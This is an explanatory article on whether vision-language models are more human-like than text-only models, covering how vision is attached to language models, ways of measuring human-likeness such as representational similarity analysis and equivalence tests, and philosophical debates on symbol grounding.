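# Whether language models that also see are more human-like than text-only models

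## How vision is added to a language model, and how models are compared with people

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The large models behind today's chatbots learned to do this from much of the public internet, and for several years they took in only text. Developers then began to connect them to images, producing vision-language models that can describe a photograph, read a chart or answer a question about a street scene. People learn many of their words while looking at the things the words stand for, so many researchers expect vision-language models to come closer to human thinking than text-only models, though others doubt it. Experiments can settle part of this dispute, but interpreting their results requires knowing how vision was added to a model, what the experimenters counted as human-like, and what else differed between the models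 they compared.

### What a text-only model learns to do

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, write out the standard recipe for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. A transformer, the type of network that nearly all of these models share, takes the embeddings of all the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The log-probability of a whole text y is then a sum over its tokens:

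log p(y) = Σ log p(y_l | y_1, …, y_{l−1})

Training uses a very large collection of text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly at each step, so that the token that actually came next receives more probability. The loss measures how far these probabilities fall short of 1, on average. In text, "the peel of a ripe banana is" is often followed by "yellow", so a model trained only on text gives that word a high probability, even though its input has never included an image of anything yellow.

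An older family of models, the best known being BERT, fills in masked words in the middle of a sentence, while newer models predict the next word. Several of the early experiments on vision use these older models. After the first round of training, called pretraining, developers usually tune a model further on instructions and good answers to them. A model without this tuning is called a base model.

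### Matching pictures with captions

One way to add vision, used in the model CLIP, does not involve next-word prediction. To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their captions from the internet. They searched for captions that contained one of 500,000 query terms and took at most 20,000 pairs for each term. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector in the same space.

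Each training step takes a batch of N picture-caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how far two vectors point the same way, for all N × N combinations of picture and caption. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false pairs. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step included over a billion false pairs. The method is called contrastive because it contrasts true pairs with false ones.

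The team first tried to predict captions word by word. This model learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than one that predicted only which words a caption contained, regardless of order. Switching from prediction to matching made learning another four times faster. However, the cognitive scientist Trott, in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, relays the hypothesis that matching does little to teach a model how objects are arranged. Two captions in a batch hardly ever differ only in a preposition, so a model can usually pick out the caption "a mug under a table" by recognising just the mug and the table.

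CLIP can sort pictures into categories it wasn't trained on by embedding the category names and picking the one whose embedding is nearest to the picture's, but it cannot write sentences. Its text encoder is small, with 63 million parameters in the base version, and learned from captions of at most 76 tokens. If a study finds CLIP's word embeddings more or less human-like than those of a large text-only model, the difference could therefore come from the training text or the training goal as well as from the pictures.

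### Joining an encoder to a finished language model

Most conversational vision-language models are built from an already trained language model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on multimodal large language models*, divide the usual design into three parts. A vision encoder, commonly a pretrained one from CLIP or one of its successors, turns the image into vectors. A connector converts those vectors into a form the language model can process, and the language model produces the answer token by token, as a text-only model does.

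The simplest connector is a small network that projects each visual vector to the length of a word embedding, so the language model can process the picture as a series of extra word-like vectors alongside the question. Query-based connectors first compress the picture into fewer vectors. Fusion-based connectors add new layers inside the language model that combine visual information with the text vectors. Whatever its type, the connector is a very small part of the system. In Alibaba's Qwen-VL, the connector has 0.08 billion parameters, the vision encoder 1.9 billion and the language model 7.7 billion, so about four fifths of the system began as a text-only model. Some systems skip the connector and use a separate captioning program to describe the picture in words for the language model. This needs no training, but the description loses information, especially about spatial layout and the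 order of events.

What happens to the language model during the joining decides what an experiment on the finished system can show. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues left theirs untouched, and named the system Frozen for it. A vision encoder turns an image x into two vectors, i_1 and i_2, which go in front of the caption, and training raises

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_l | i_1, i_2, y_1, …, y_{l−1})

by changing the vision encoder only. The error signal passes back through the language model without altering it. Take the picture away, and what remains is the original text-only model, number for number. Whatever Frozen can do with pictures, its handling of plain text cannot be any more human-like than its parent's.

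Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, went further with LLaVA. They used a single matrix to connect a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, an open language model already tuned for conversation. In the first stage, they trained only the matrix, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. In the second, they trained the matrix and the language model together, using 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images for the chatbot version. A language-only version of GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and lists of object positions, without receiving the images. The language model therefore learned partly from the prose of a stronger text-only model, and any gain over Vicuna on a language test could come from that prose as easily as from visual information.

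Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, falls between freezing a language model and fully retraining it. It keeps the original parameters fixed and learns small corrections to them. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, study models made with LoRA and with full retraining. Idefics2's developers used LoRA to adapt the text-only Mistral-7B. The developers of Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL continued to train the whole language model, on roughly 1.4 trillion and 400 billion tokens respectively. A null result from Idefics2 may only mean that LoRA changed the language model very little.

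### Training on words and pictures from the start

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, describe late fusion as the dominant approach. It joins a vision encoder and a language model that have already been trained separately. They object that the two parts learned from different data and for different goals. They instead train a single network from scratch on text and images together. It has no separate vision encoder. One layer turns small patches of an image directly into embeddings, which are placed among the word embeddings in the sequence.

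Such models are usually called "native", but the label alone doesn't guarantee that a model learned words and pictures together. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) divides native models into mid-fusion and early-fusion designs according to how deeply the inputs mix, and reserves "early fusion" for systems in which all inputs share one embedding space and one network. *NaViL* (2025) also counts a model as native if it starts from an already trained language model, which made training converge much faster and mostly gave better results.

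Models trained jointly on images and text are often still trained only to predict text. In LLaVA and the models that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch, the loss is computed only on text tokens, so images affect what the models learn only to the extent that they help predict words. Some models, such as Transfusion, also learn to generate images.

All the leading models of late 2026 take images as well as text. Their makers publish little about how they trained them and offer no text-only versions for comparison, so outsiders cannot work out what vision contributed. Clean comparisons therefore come mostly from smaller open models, often with 8 billion parameters or fewer, whose construction is known. Trott limits a review to open models for the same reason, but warns that some of them do badly on tasks at which the leading models excel, and that findings about today's models may not hold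 for better ones. This warning applies to much of the evidence on whether vision makes models more human-like.

### Three meanings of "human-like"

Sometimes "human-like" means that a model matches human scores. If people answer 95% of the questions on a test correctly and a model does too, the model counts as human-like on that test. This definition compares ability and reveals little about how the model reached its answers. It also becomes odd once a model outscores people, because any further improvement moves the model away from the human score.

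In a stricter sense, a model is human-like if it makes choices and errors similar to people's. Suppose a person and a model each miss 10 questions out of 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about one by chance. Sharing eight would suggest that the same things are hard for both, which we couldn't tell from their identical scores of 90%. Researchers also compare models' and people's answers to questions that have no correct answer, such as how rough a pineapple is on a scale from 0 to 5, and compare models with records of human behaviour, such as eye movements during reading.

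The remaining meaning of "human-like" concerns a model's internal representations. A model is human-like in this sense if it organises concepts as people do, with lemons close to bananas and far from hammers, or if its internal vectors predict human brain activity. To test the vectors, researchers record brain activity while people read or listen. They fit a regression from the model's vectors to the recordings for part of the material, then check how well it predicts the recordings for the rest. Accurate predictions show that the vectors hold information related to the recorded activity, but not that the model and the brain compute in the same way.

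A model can be more human-like in one of these senses but not in another, even within a single experiment. In the reading study of Wu and colleagues, two vision-language models predicted readers' backward eye movements better than the text-only models they were built from, but were no better at predicting activity across the cortex. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), which sets out a common framework for comparing the internal organisation of people and machines, also treats as a separate question whether a closer internal match would lead to more similar behaviour. A paper that reports "more human-like" models has usually measured one of these kinds of similarity, and the reader has to check which.

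### Visual training and visual input

Images can help a model during training or when it is answering a question, and many disputes come from confusing the two. The effect of visual training is the difference that learning from images makes when the model later receives only text. The effect of visual input is the difference that including an image with the question makes.

In a hypothetical example, a text-only model answers 60% of a set of questions about everyday objects. The vision-language model built from it answers 61% from the same text, and 75% when each question comes with a photograph. Visual training therefore adds 1 percentage point, and visual input adds another 14. Reporting that "vision adds 15 points" would be accurate, but it would badly mislead readers who want to know whether learning from pictures changed the model's grasp of words. Frozen is the extreme case, because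 visual training has no effect by construction, while visual input can have a large one.

A sighted adult who reads a story in a brain scanner has a lifetime of visual experience but sees no pictures of the story, so the fair comparison is with a vision-language model that receives only text. If the people in an experiment look at photographs, the model should receive them too. A text-only model can only be given written descriptions of the photographs, so its results depend partly on the quality of those descriptions.

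Researchers remove the image in different ways. Wu and colleagues gave their vision-language models no image and no placeholder for one. Other experimenters supply a black or empty picture, which is still an input and may affect the answer. It also matters whether the image is removed during training or only at test time. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained a "blind" version of Frozen on blacked-out images, and it still answered 26.2% of the questions in a standard test about pictures, against 29.5% for the version that received the images. Without the blind version, a reader might have credited nearly all of the 29.5% to sight. Blanking the images only at test time would instead have shown how much one finished model relies on them.

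### Comparing how two systems organise concepts

A model stores "banana" as a few thousand numbers, and a brain scan records it as activity at thousands of points, but there is no given match between the numbers and the points. Finding one is difficult and generally requires a separate set of data, as *Representational geometry* explains. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by measuring the distances between items within each system and then comparing those distances across systems. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the square table it uses, which has the same items along both sides, zeros on the diagonal, and in every other cell a number for how differently the system responds to the two items. The comparison requires only one such table for people and one for a model, both covering the same items.

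This example uses invented distances between a banana, a lemon and a hammer, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the closest pair.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana–lemon | 0.2 (1) | 0.3 (1) | 0.1 (1) |
| banana–hammer | 0.8 (2) | 0.9 (3) | 0.6 (2) |
| lemon–hammer | 0.9 (3) | 0.8 (2) | 0.7 (3) |

The usual score is the rank correlation between two columns, which is 1 when their orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. For n pairs, where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Model A swaps two adjacent ranks out of three, so Σd² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Model B orders the pairs as people do, so it scores 1.0. Its distances are all shorter than people's, but this doesn't affect the score because ranks don't depend on overall scale.

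Model B scores twice as high as Model A, but this is weak evidence that it is twice as human-like. Both models correctly place the two fruits close together and the hammer far from them. Model A loses half its score for misjudging whether a lemon or a banana is further from a hammer, where the human distances differ by only 0.1. An ordinary correlation, which uses the distances themselves, gives 0.96 for A and 1.00 for B, so the choice of formula creates most of the gap. Three pairs also have only six possible orders, so a model that ordered them at random would score a perfect 1.0 one time in six. Real studies use many more items (100 items make 4,950 pairs), which makes a perfect score by luck very unlikely, but their scores can still mislead. If half the items are fruits and half are tools, a model can score well by separating the two groups even if its order within each group is nothing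 like people's.

The method can also compare two models with each other. Wu and colleagues used it to measure how much each vision-language model had changed from its text-only parent, using 148 plain sentences. Idefics2, which was adapted with LoRA, had a similarity of 0.95 to its parent. The two fully retrained models had similarities of 0.90 and 0.81 to theirs, while two unrelated models had a similarity of 0.57 to each other.

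People do not fully agree with one another, which limits how high any score of this kind can be. Suppose half the people asked place the lemon further from the hammer than the banana, and the other half do the reverse. Models A and B then both average 0.75 when compared with individuals, so their scores no longer differ. The best possible answer, which makes the two hammer distances equal, reaches only 0.87. This is the noise ceiling, the highest match a model could be expected to reach given how much people differ.

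*Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives the ceiling an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is the score of the table that best fits all the participants, which no model can beat. For the lower bound, researchers work out the best table from all participants but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each person. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* uses a simple form of the lower bound, the correlation between one participant's table and the average of everyone else's. A model that scores 0.3 has captured nearly everything the data can show if the ceiling is 0.35, but has missed most of what people share if the ceiling is 0.9. If two models both reach the ceiling, researchers need better recordings to tell them apart.

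### What spoils a comparison, and what helps

Off-the-shelf text-only and vision-language models differ in much besides vision. The newer model may be larger, trained on different and often more text, and more heavily tuned. Its training data may also be recent enough to include the test questions. Any of these differences can affect results more than vision does. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained models of several sizes with and without images. On text-only tests of spatial reasoning, scores rose by about 25 percentage points from the smallest to the largest model trained without images, while training the largest model with images added about 4 points. Someone who compared a small text-only model with a larger vision-language model, without accounting for size, would have attributed the whole gain to vision.

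The first remedy is to compare a text-only model with a vision-language model built from it or from the same line of models. The two then share the size and architecture of the language part and much of their training history. Wu and colleagues also used base models in their reading study so that neither model in a pair had been tuned on instructions. A serious problem remains because the vision-language model goes through additional training that includes text. In their pairs, the additional data ranged from about 225 billion text tokens and 1.5 billion images to 1.4 trillion tokens of text and images. As they acknowledge, testing both models on plain text cannot separate the effect of the images from the effect of the additional text.

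A control trained on the captions without the images closes much of that gap. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021), in *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, used such controls for two models of the BERT family, one trained on photographs with captions and the other on about 300,000 cooking videos with transcripts of their speech. They trained each control on the same words as the original model but without the visual input, and kept the architecture, starting point and length of training as similar as they could. On a test of practical knowledge about objects, the simplest way of reading out the models' answers gave 55.4% for ordinary BERT, 57.9% for the control trained only on the transcripts and 58.5% for the model that also had the video. A comparison with ordinary BERT alone would have credited the video with about three points, most of which came from the words.

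Comparisons of models trained from scratch have a similar problem. In their scaling study, Wu and colleagues held ordinary text at 250 billion tokens and added between zero and 75 billion tokens of images with their accompanying text, so the models trained with images were also trained on more text. *More Than Seeing*, the follow-up by largely the same group, removes this difference. Wu and colleagues trained both models in each pair on the same documents in the same order, including captions. For one model, they replaced every image embedding with a fixed, empty padding embedding, which kept the sequences the same length. They trained pairs at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters.

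This is the cleanest control so far, but it has limits. There is only one pair of models at each size, so chance differences between training runs could be mistaken for an effect of vision. The largest models are small by the standards of late 2026. Unlike an ordinary text-only model, the padded twin also spent part of its training predicting captions for pictures it never received.

Even a well-matched comparison often produces two nearly equal scores, and interpreting them depends on the statistics. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference between the models and measures the evidence against that assumption. A non-significant result may mean that there is no difference, or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one. Papers quite often report "no significant difference" and then describe the two models as if they had been shown to be the same.

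An equivalence test presumes that a difference is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.01 in the correlation with brain activity, then runs one test of whether the data rule out a true difference above +0.01 and another of whether they rule out one below −0.01. The researcher can call the difference negligible only if the data rule out both. Suppose two experiments each estimate a difference of 0.001, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.032 in the first and from −0.002 to 0.004 in the second. An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either. The equivalence test supports calling the difference negligible in the second experiment, whose interval lies entirely between −0.01 and +0.01, but is inconclusive for the first.

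The main weakness is the choice of bound. Wu and colleagues used ±0.01 on a transformed correlation scale, which they had not registered in advance, though they report the same result at half and at twice that value. Whether 0.01 is negligible depends on how well the models predict the brain. It is small next to a correlation of 0.3, but it is a third of a correlation of 0.03. An average can also pass the test even if the models differ for certain sentences or brain regions.

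The brain comparison in that study used 50 readers and three main pairs of models. Fifty readers are enough to establish with some confidence whether Qwen2-VL differs from Qwen2. But three pairs of models are too small a sample to establish what visual training does to language models in general, however many readers take part.

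## Why seeing might, or might not, make a model think more like a person

People expect sight to make language models more human-like because of an old idea about thought and meaning. Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image. In the narrower modern version, a word means something to people because they have encountered the thing it stands for. This gives a reason to expect vision-language models to come closer to human thinking than text-only models do. Some philosophers reject the idea, while others accept it but doubt that seeing photographs of things counts as encountering them.

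### Learning words from other words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters. A person who already speaks a language might still decipher them, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, by drawing on what people are likely to write about. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would have nothing to draw on. Harnad added in a footnote that all of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary, and a language model trained on the internet is in a similar situation.

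The argument's first premise is that a program that manipulates symbols only by their shape has no access to what they stand for. Its second is that human words mean something to their users without an outside interpreter. If both are true, a mind must be more than a system for manipulating symbols.

Harnad's solution was to build meaning up from the senses. A person first forms "iconic" representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the eye or ear. These are enough to tell two horses apart. To call something a horse, the person also needs a "categorical" representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" is attached to this second representation. Most other words can then be learned through language. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by sight, and hears that a zebra is a horse with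 stripes, could recognize a zebra the first time they saw one. On this account, a model wouldn't need to see everything, because sight would ground a base of elementary words and descriptions would extend the benefit to other words.

But Harnad was criticising the rule-based AI of the time, and the paper proposes a neural network as the component that learns to recognise horses. A modern language model is a neural network. Its embedding for "horse" isn't an arbitrary mark, because training has placed it near the embeddings of words that people use in similar ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept this difference but argue that the problem remains. An embedding's position reflects how "horse" relates to other words, and those relations alone don't connect any of the words to horses.

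In a second footnote to his paper, Harnad wrote that grounding is a problem for models of the mind but not for AI in general, because a machine can do its job without having meanings of its own. A text-only model could therefore match people on every written test and still be ungrounded in Harnad's sense.

### The octopus and the pile of photographs

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models and defined its terms more precisely. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes, its form. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey, and understanding as recovering i from e. They conclude that a text-only model can't learn how expressions relate to intents, because its training data contains only expressions.

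In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies and eventually starts impersonating one of the islanders. It handles small talk easily, but when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!". When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it doesn't know what she is talking about. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a text-only model of the time, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

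That part of the argument has held up poorly, because later text-only models give sensible advice about sticks and bears and can explain how to build a catapult. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that enough text would be sufficient. They replied that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so no stock of memorised replies could cover them all, and that a reader who finds a reply meaningful may have supplied the meaning. But current models don't merely repeat stored replies, and if readers can supply the meaning of any good answer, good answers aren't evidence either way. The argument holds up better for pointing, since an octopus that has never encountered a coconut could not pick one out from a row of objects, however well it used the word.

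A less famous thought experiment in the same paper bears more directly on vision-language models. Suppose a model trains on English text and also on a huge pile of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping, it would fail, according to Bender and Koller, because it has never had a link between the word and the animal. Two kinds of input are not enough on this view, and the link between them does the work. (The premise is open to question, since separately trained vision and language models turn out to arrange things in increasingly similar ways, which might let a learner match the two piles by their structure.)

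Captions provide such a link, and Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from text paired with photographs, to the extent that the data reflects what people intended. Children get something richer because they learn words in joint attention, when child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. In one study that Bender and Koller cite, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new label from someone who was looking at the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

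### What sight could add to text

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a research programme. It sorts what a learner can draw on into five widening "world scopes": a curated collection of text, the internet, perception, embodiment (acting in the world) and social life. Each scope is supposed to supply something the previous one can't.

Bisk and colleagues begin their case for perception with reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what they assume everyone can see. Writers mention a sheep's colour more often when it is black than when it is white, for example. A model with access to endless hours of video would be less affected by these gaps. Bisk and colleagues expected its advantage to be greatest in situations that people seldom write about, such as whether a particular car will fit through a particular tunnel.

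The obvious objection is that the internet is so large that even rarely mentioned facts appear thousands of times. Bisk and colleagues thought in 2020 that models would soon have little more to learn from text. They pointed to a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which a model with 175 billion parameters still got a quarter of the items wrong. Text-only models kept improving for years afterwards, so that result was weak evidence of a limit. The point about reporting bias is harder to dismiss, because more text from the same kind of writer leaves out the same things. It is uncertain how much a good learner can infer from what writers do mention. People blind from birth learn a great deal from language about how animals look, though they learn least about colour.

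The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's theory of grounded cognition makes a stronger claim, that concepts are partly made of sensory material. On this theory, when someone thinks of a lemon, their brain partly re-creates the states it was in when it perceived lemons. Studies of comprehension provide evidence for something like this. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) recounts that language about bodily movement activates brain regions that handle movement, and that the psycholinguist Rolf Zwaan describes readers as "immersed experiencers" who simulate the situation they are reading about.

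Activity in those regions might be a by-product of understanding instead of a part of it. The theory also has difficulty with abstract ideas, since it is hard to say which sensations make up the number two. Chalmers (2024) reviews this dispute in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* and finds a current consensus that some human concepts have sensory parts and others, particularly in mathematics, probably don't. Barsalou also allows that an AI system might have concepts without any sensory parts. If only concepts such as "red" and "striped" have them, visual training should still help, because a text-only model should differ from people mainly on those concepts.

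### Whether two inputs make one representation

Researchers who call human cognition holistic usually mean that it combines several senses in one representation of a thing. A person's idea of a lemon includes its colour, smell, sourness and the feel of its skin, and any of these can bring the others to mind. Trott argues that this redundancy is useful because if one source fails or misleads, the others can fill the gap or correct it.

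A vision-language model takes in both images and text, but only vision is a sense, and the model doesn't necessarily combine the two. *Grounded and Well-rounded* (Mickus, Zosa and Paperno, 2023) distinguishes weak grounding from strong. Grounding is weak if the model's whole computation can be split into two functions, g ∘ f, where f translates each input into a common format and g does the task. In that case the model has learned only a translation from images, and g could be the same in a model that had never seen anything. Grounding is strong if the split is impossible because experience with one kind of input has changed how the model processes another. A strongly grounded model would process plain text differently because it had seen images, and holistic cognition in the human sense requires at least that.

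One study tested whether the kind of input a model learns from affects the words it predicts, using small networks that wrote English captions for videos. Some worked from the video, some from a Chinese caption and some from another English caption, while others learned to handle several of these inputs. The researchers chose sets of 40 models with nearly equal accuracy, so that differences between sets would not simply reflect quality, and measured how often two models predicted the same next word. When each model worked from its own kind of input, two models with the same training agreed more often than two with different training in 88% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. When every model received only an English caption, including those that had also learned from video or Chinese, the figure was 52%.

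The remaining two points were statistically reliable, and Mickus and colleagues count them as evidence of strong grounding. The effect is very small, and part of it may come from the Chinese captions. The design also limited what could change, because the networks read English through a fixed copy of BERT and learned only to write. Still, the result shows that training on images can affect how a model handles text. It does not show whether this makes the model more human-like, since Mickus and colleagues compared the models with each other and not with people.

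Conflicting information gives a different view of how well a system combines its inputs. Suppose you judge the width of a box by looking at it and feeling it. If the typical errors of sight and touch are σ_v and σ_t, and are independent, the most accurate estimate gives sight the weight

w_v = σ_t² / (σ_v² + σ_t²)

and touch the rest. With errors of 1 cm for sight and 2 cm for touch, sight gets a weight of 4/5. If the box looks 10 cm wide and feels 15 cm wide, the best estimate is 11 cm. In fog that doubles the error of sight, the weights become equal and the estimate moves to 12.5 cm. People follow this rule fairly well. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave six vision-language models images and texts that disagreed, and varied how reliable each was. The models shifted their weight in the right direction, but only between 11% and 82% as steeply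 as the rule requires, and many answers simply copied the text.

Current models combine visual information with text, but to varying degrees and less well than an ideal observer. Giving a model both inputs makes a holistic representation possible, but researchers have to measure how far each model has developed one.

### The case that text is enough

Chalmers denies the premise behind these arguments, that thought requires the senses. A "pure thinker" would be a being that thinks but has never had any senses or mental images. It might start with arithmetic, judge that one and one make two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. This seems to involve no contradiction, and Chalmers holds that what we can coherently conceive is possible unless something specific rules it out. Pure thinkers would be ruled out if all thought depended on perception, a body, action or the surroundings,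 as some theories claim. Chalmers finds good evidence that some thought depends on these things, but little that all thought must.

The most serious reply is that thinking may have a hidden nature that science could discover, as it discovered that water is H₂O. If all human thought turned out to involve some sensory process, a machine without that process would be doing something that only resembles thinking. Chalmers calls this "schminking" and answers that a machine that schminks would be on a par with us in every way that matters.

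Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that thinking without senses is possible. It does not show that an actual language model thinks, which Chalmers expressly leaves open, or that such thinking would be like ours. Chalmers's pure thinkers do not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or walking and dancing, and perhaps not space as we experience it. They know the outside world mainly through its structure, somewhat as physics describes it. Language helps them a great deal, because they can then refer to water or Barack Obama by picking up the words from people who have encountered them, but they would still understand "red" only at second hand. Someone who accepts the argument could therefore consistently expect sight to make a model more human-like in just these areas.

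A separate argument in the same paper implies that seeing would bring no gain. Suppose developers described in text everything in a vision-language model's training images, and trained a text-only model on those descriptions. Chalmers expects the two models to do equally well on tasks given in words, if they are similar in design and powerful enough, because translating between images and text would be almost trivial for such models. Chalmers also points out that versions of GPT-4 with and without vision got similar scores on standard exams, though law exams are unlikely to show an effect of sight.

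The argument is weakest in its use of the phrase "powerful enough". Chalmers draws an analogy with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. If Mary were an ideal reasoner, she might be able to answer every question about red before leaving the room. Chalmers concedes that an ordinary human Mary would probably find some questions easier after seeing a tomato, and real language models are surely closer to the ordinary Mary. The condition of equal information is also hard to meet, because real text leaves out much of what photographs contain. Sight may therefore add quite a lot in practice even if it adds nothing in principle, so Chalmers and Bisk and colleagues can both be right.

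### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend text-only models by attacking Bender and Koller's assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" has a meaning even though we can't point at it, and so does "perpetual motion machine", even though no such machine could exist. Even "postage stamp" isn't tied to the familiar scrap of paper. We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that ants make from scent. These all share the role of something you pay for and attach to a letter to get the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts.

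They also need to show that text can teach those relations. They argue that people's concepts shape what people write, so a learner can work back from the writing to the concepts, as physicists worked out gravity from the movement of the moon. One of their examples is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its input never includes zinc ions, but it has inferred enough from protein structures that it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where an ion would sit.

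Critics doubt that conceptual roles can be separated from the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that conceptual-role theory works best for logical words such as "and", whose use a few rules of inference can determine, and that a model doesn't mean anything even by those. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), the role of a word like "cat" includes a step from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat", and steps from words to action. A text-only model lacks these steps and has only the links between words.

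Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a role, important for some concepts and irrelevant to others. On this view, the octopus lacks part of the concept but not all of it, like someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O. A text-only model might also have reference without perception. Most of us have never seen Kripke or an electron, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that many philosophers hold we can still refer to them because other speakers passed the words down to us. Whether a model belongs to the community of speakers in the relevant sense is disputed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

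Piantadosi and Hill write that further senses would clearly enrich a model's concepts, and that acting and perceiving as we do might produce the most human-like understanding. They disagree with Bender and Koller about whether a text-only model has any understanding to begin with, not about whether vision would add to it.

### Why attached vision might change little

One can believe that words need a connection to the world and still doubt that a vision encoder provides it. Harnad rejected the idea that a finished symbol system "need only be hooked up to peripheral devices" in order to see. In Harnad's view, picking out the objects that symbols refer to was nearly the whole problem of cognition. Most current vision-language models come close to the system Harnad rejected, since their developers attach a vision encoder to a language model already trained on text. But the encoders learned to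 connect pictures with words, much as Harnad recommended, so Harnad's paper supports both sides. These models still differ from Harnad's proposal in that they learn words first, rather than building them from the categories.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding ties a representation to perception and movement. Relational grounding ties it to other representations, communicative grounding to what speakers have in common, and epistemic grounding to a store of knowledge. Referential grounding, the kind they consider essential, connects an internal state to the thing it is about. It requires the right kind of causal history, and they argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

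Training on images is not enough to give a model's internal states the function of tracking how things are. A vision-language model learns from images much as it learns from text, by picking up on what tends to occur together. For example, it gives a picture of a lemon and the word "lemon" similar vectors because the two often appear together. After pretraining a text-only model, developers commonly have people rate its answers and train it to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters prefer true answers, this training can give the model's internal states the function of tracking how things are without any images.

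For Coelho Mollo and Millière, causal contact with an object is not enough; the system's history must have made its states stand for the object. As Harnad observed, the image in a camera does not mean the object in front of it. Their conclusion seems backwards if judged by causal contact alone, since light from an actual lemon shaped the pixels of the photograph, whereas the rater's opinion of an answer about lemons is several steps removed from any fruit. A vision-language model might meet their condition with further training. They also do not claim that any model understands language, so their argument leaves open how human-like a model's behaviour will be.

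In *AGI is Not Multimodal*, Spiegel (2025) makes an argument about intelligence as a whole. Spiegel argues that current models succeeded because they scaled well on the available hardware, not because anyone had found a thoughtful solution to the problem of intelligence. Adding images and sound to large modular networks, on this view, extends the same approach and still leaves out the tacit, bodily understanding on which human intelligence rests. An opponent can answer that engineers' reasons for choosing a method don't limit what it can learn. Spiegel's argument then depends on the claim that bodily understanding is missing and matters, which Spiegel shares with those who think that models need a body.

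If attached vision stays outside the reasoning, the model is weakly grounded in Mickus and colleagues' sense. Frozen was built that way. But in most later systems, developers also retrain the language model, so we can't tell from the design alone whether vision has changed the reasoning.

### Why pictures might not be enough

Bisk and colleagues argue that models need perception, but they don't think perception is enough. They expect a model that has only watched videos to fail at judging whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee, because it has never thrown anything. A video shows only what happened, so a learner has to try a different plate to find out what would happen with it.

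They also ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A model may learn from the internet that oranges and baseballs both roll. Video might also show that an orange gives way when squeezed, but it could mislead the model about force, since people treat baseballs much more roughly. Someone who has held all three knows that an orange and a baseball have a similar weight and texture, so they can be handled in similar ways, while an orange and a banana both have a peel and can be eaten. People rely partly on such knowledge when they judge how alike two things are.

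*A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) starts from the philosophical premises that people experience the world only through a body, that their actions shape what they perceive, and that they make sense of things in an environment they share with others. If so, grounding symbols in experience would require an agent that moves and acts among other agents. Trott reaches a milder conclusion, that vision-language models have made a start on grounding, though it is very narrow and mostly passive.

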